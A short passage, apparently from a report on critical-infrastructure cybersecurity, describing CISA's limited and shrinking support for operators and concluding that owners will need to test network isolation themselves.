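Government help is also limited. CISA has begun assessing how well some operators can isolate themselves, and in May it had approval to hire 329 people, with priority for its regional teams. Alger's *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* reports that by September the agency was reducing services for critical infrastructure after budget cuts. That month it was still preparing its advice on recovery. In October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*, its acting director said practice exercises were about to launch but gave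 no date. Turbines ordered this year will probably arrive before a government assessor does, so owners will have to test isolation themselves by unplugging the cables and seeing what stops working.
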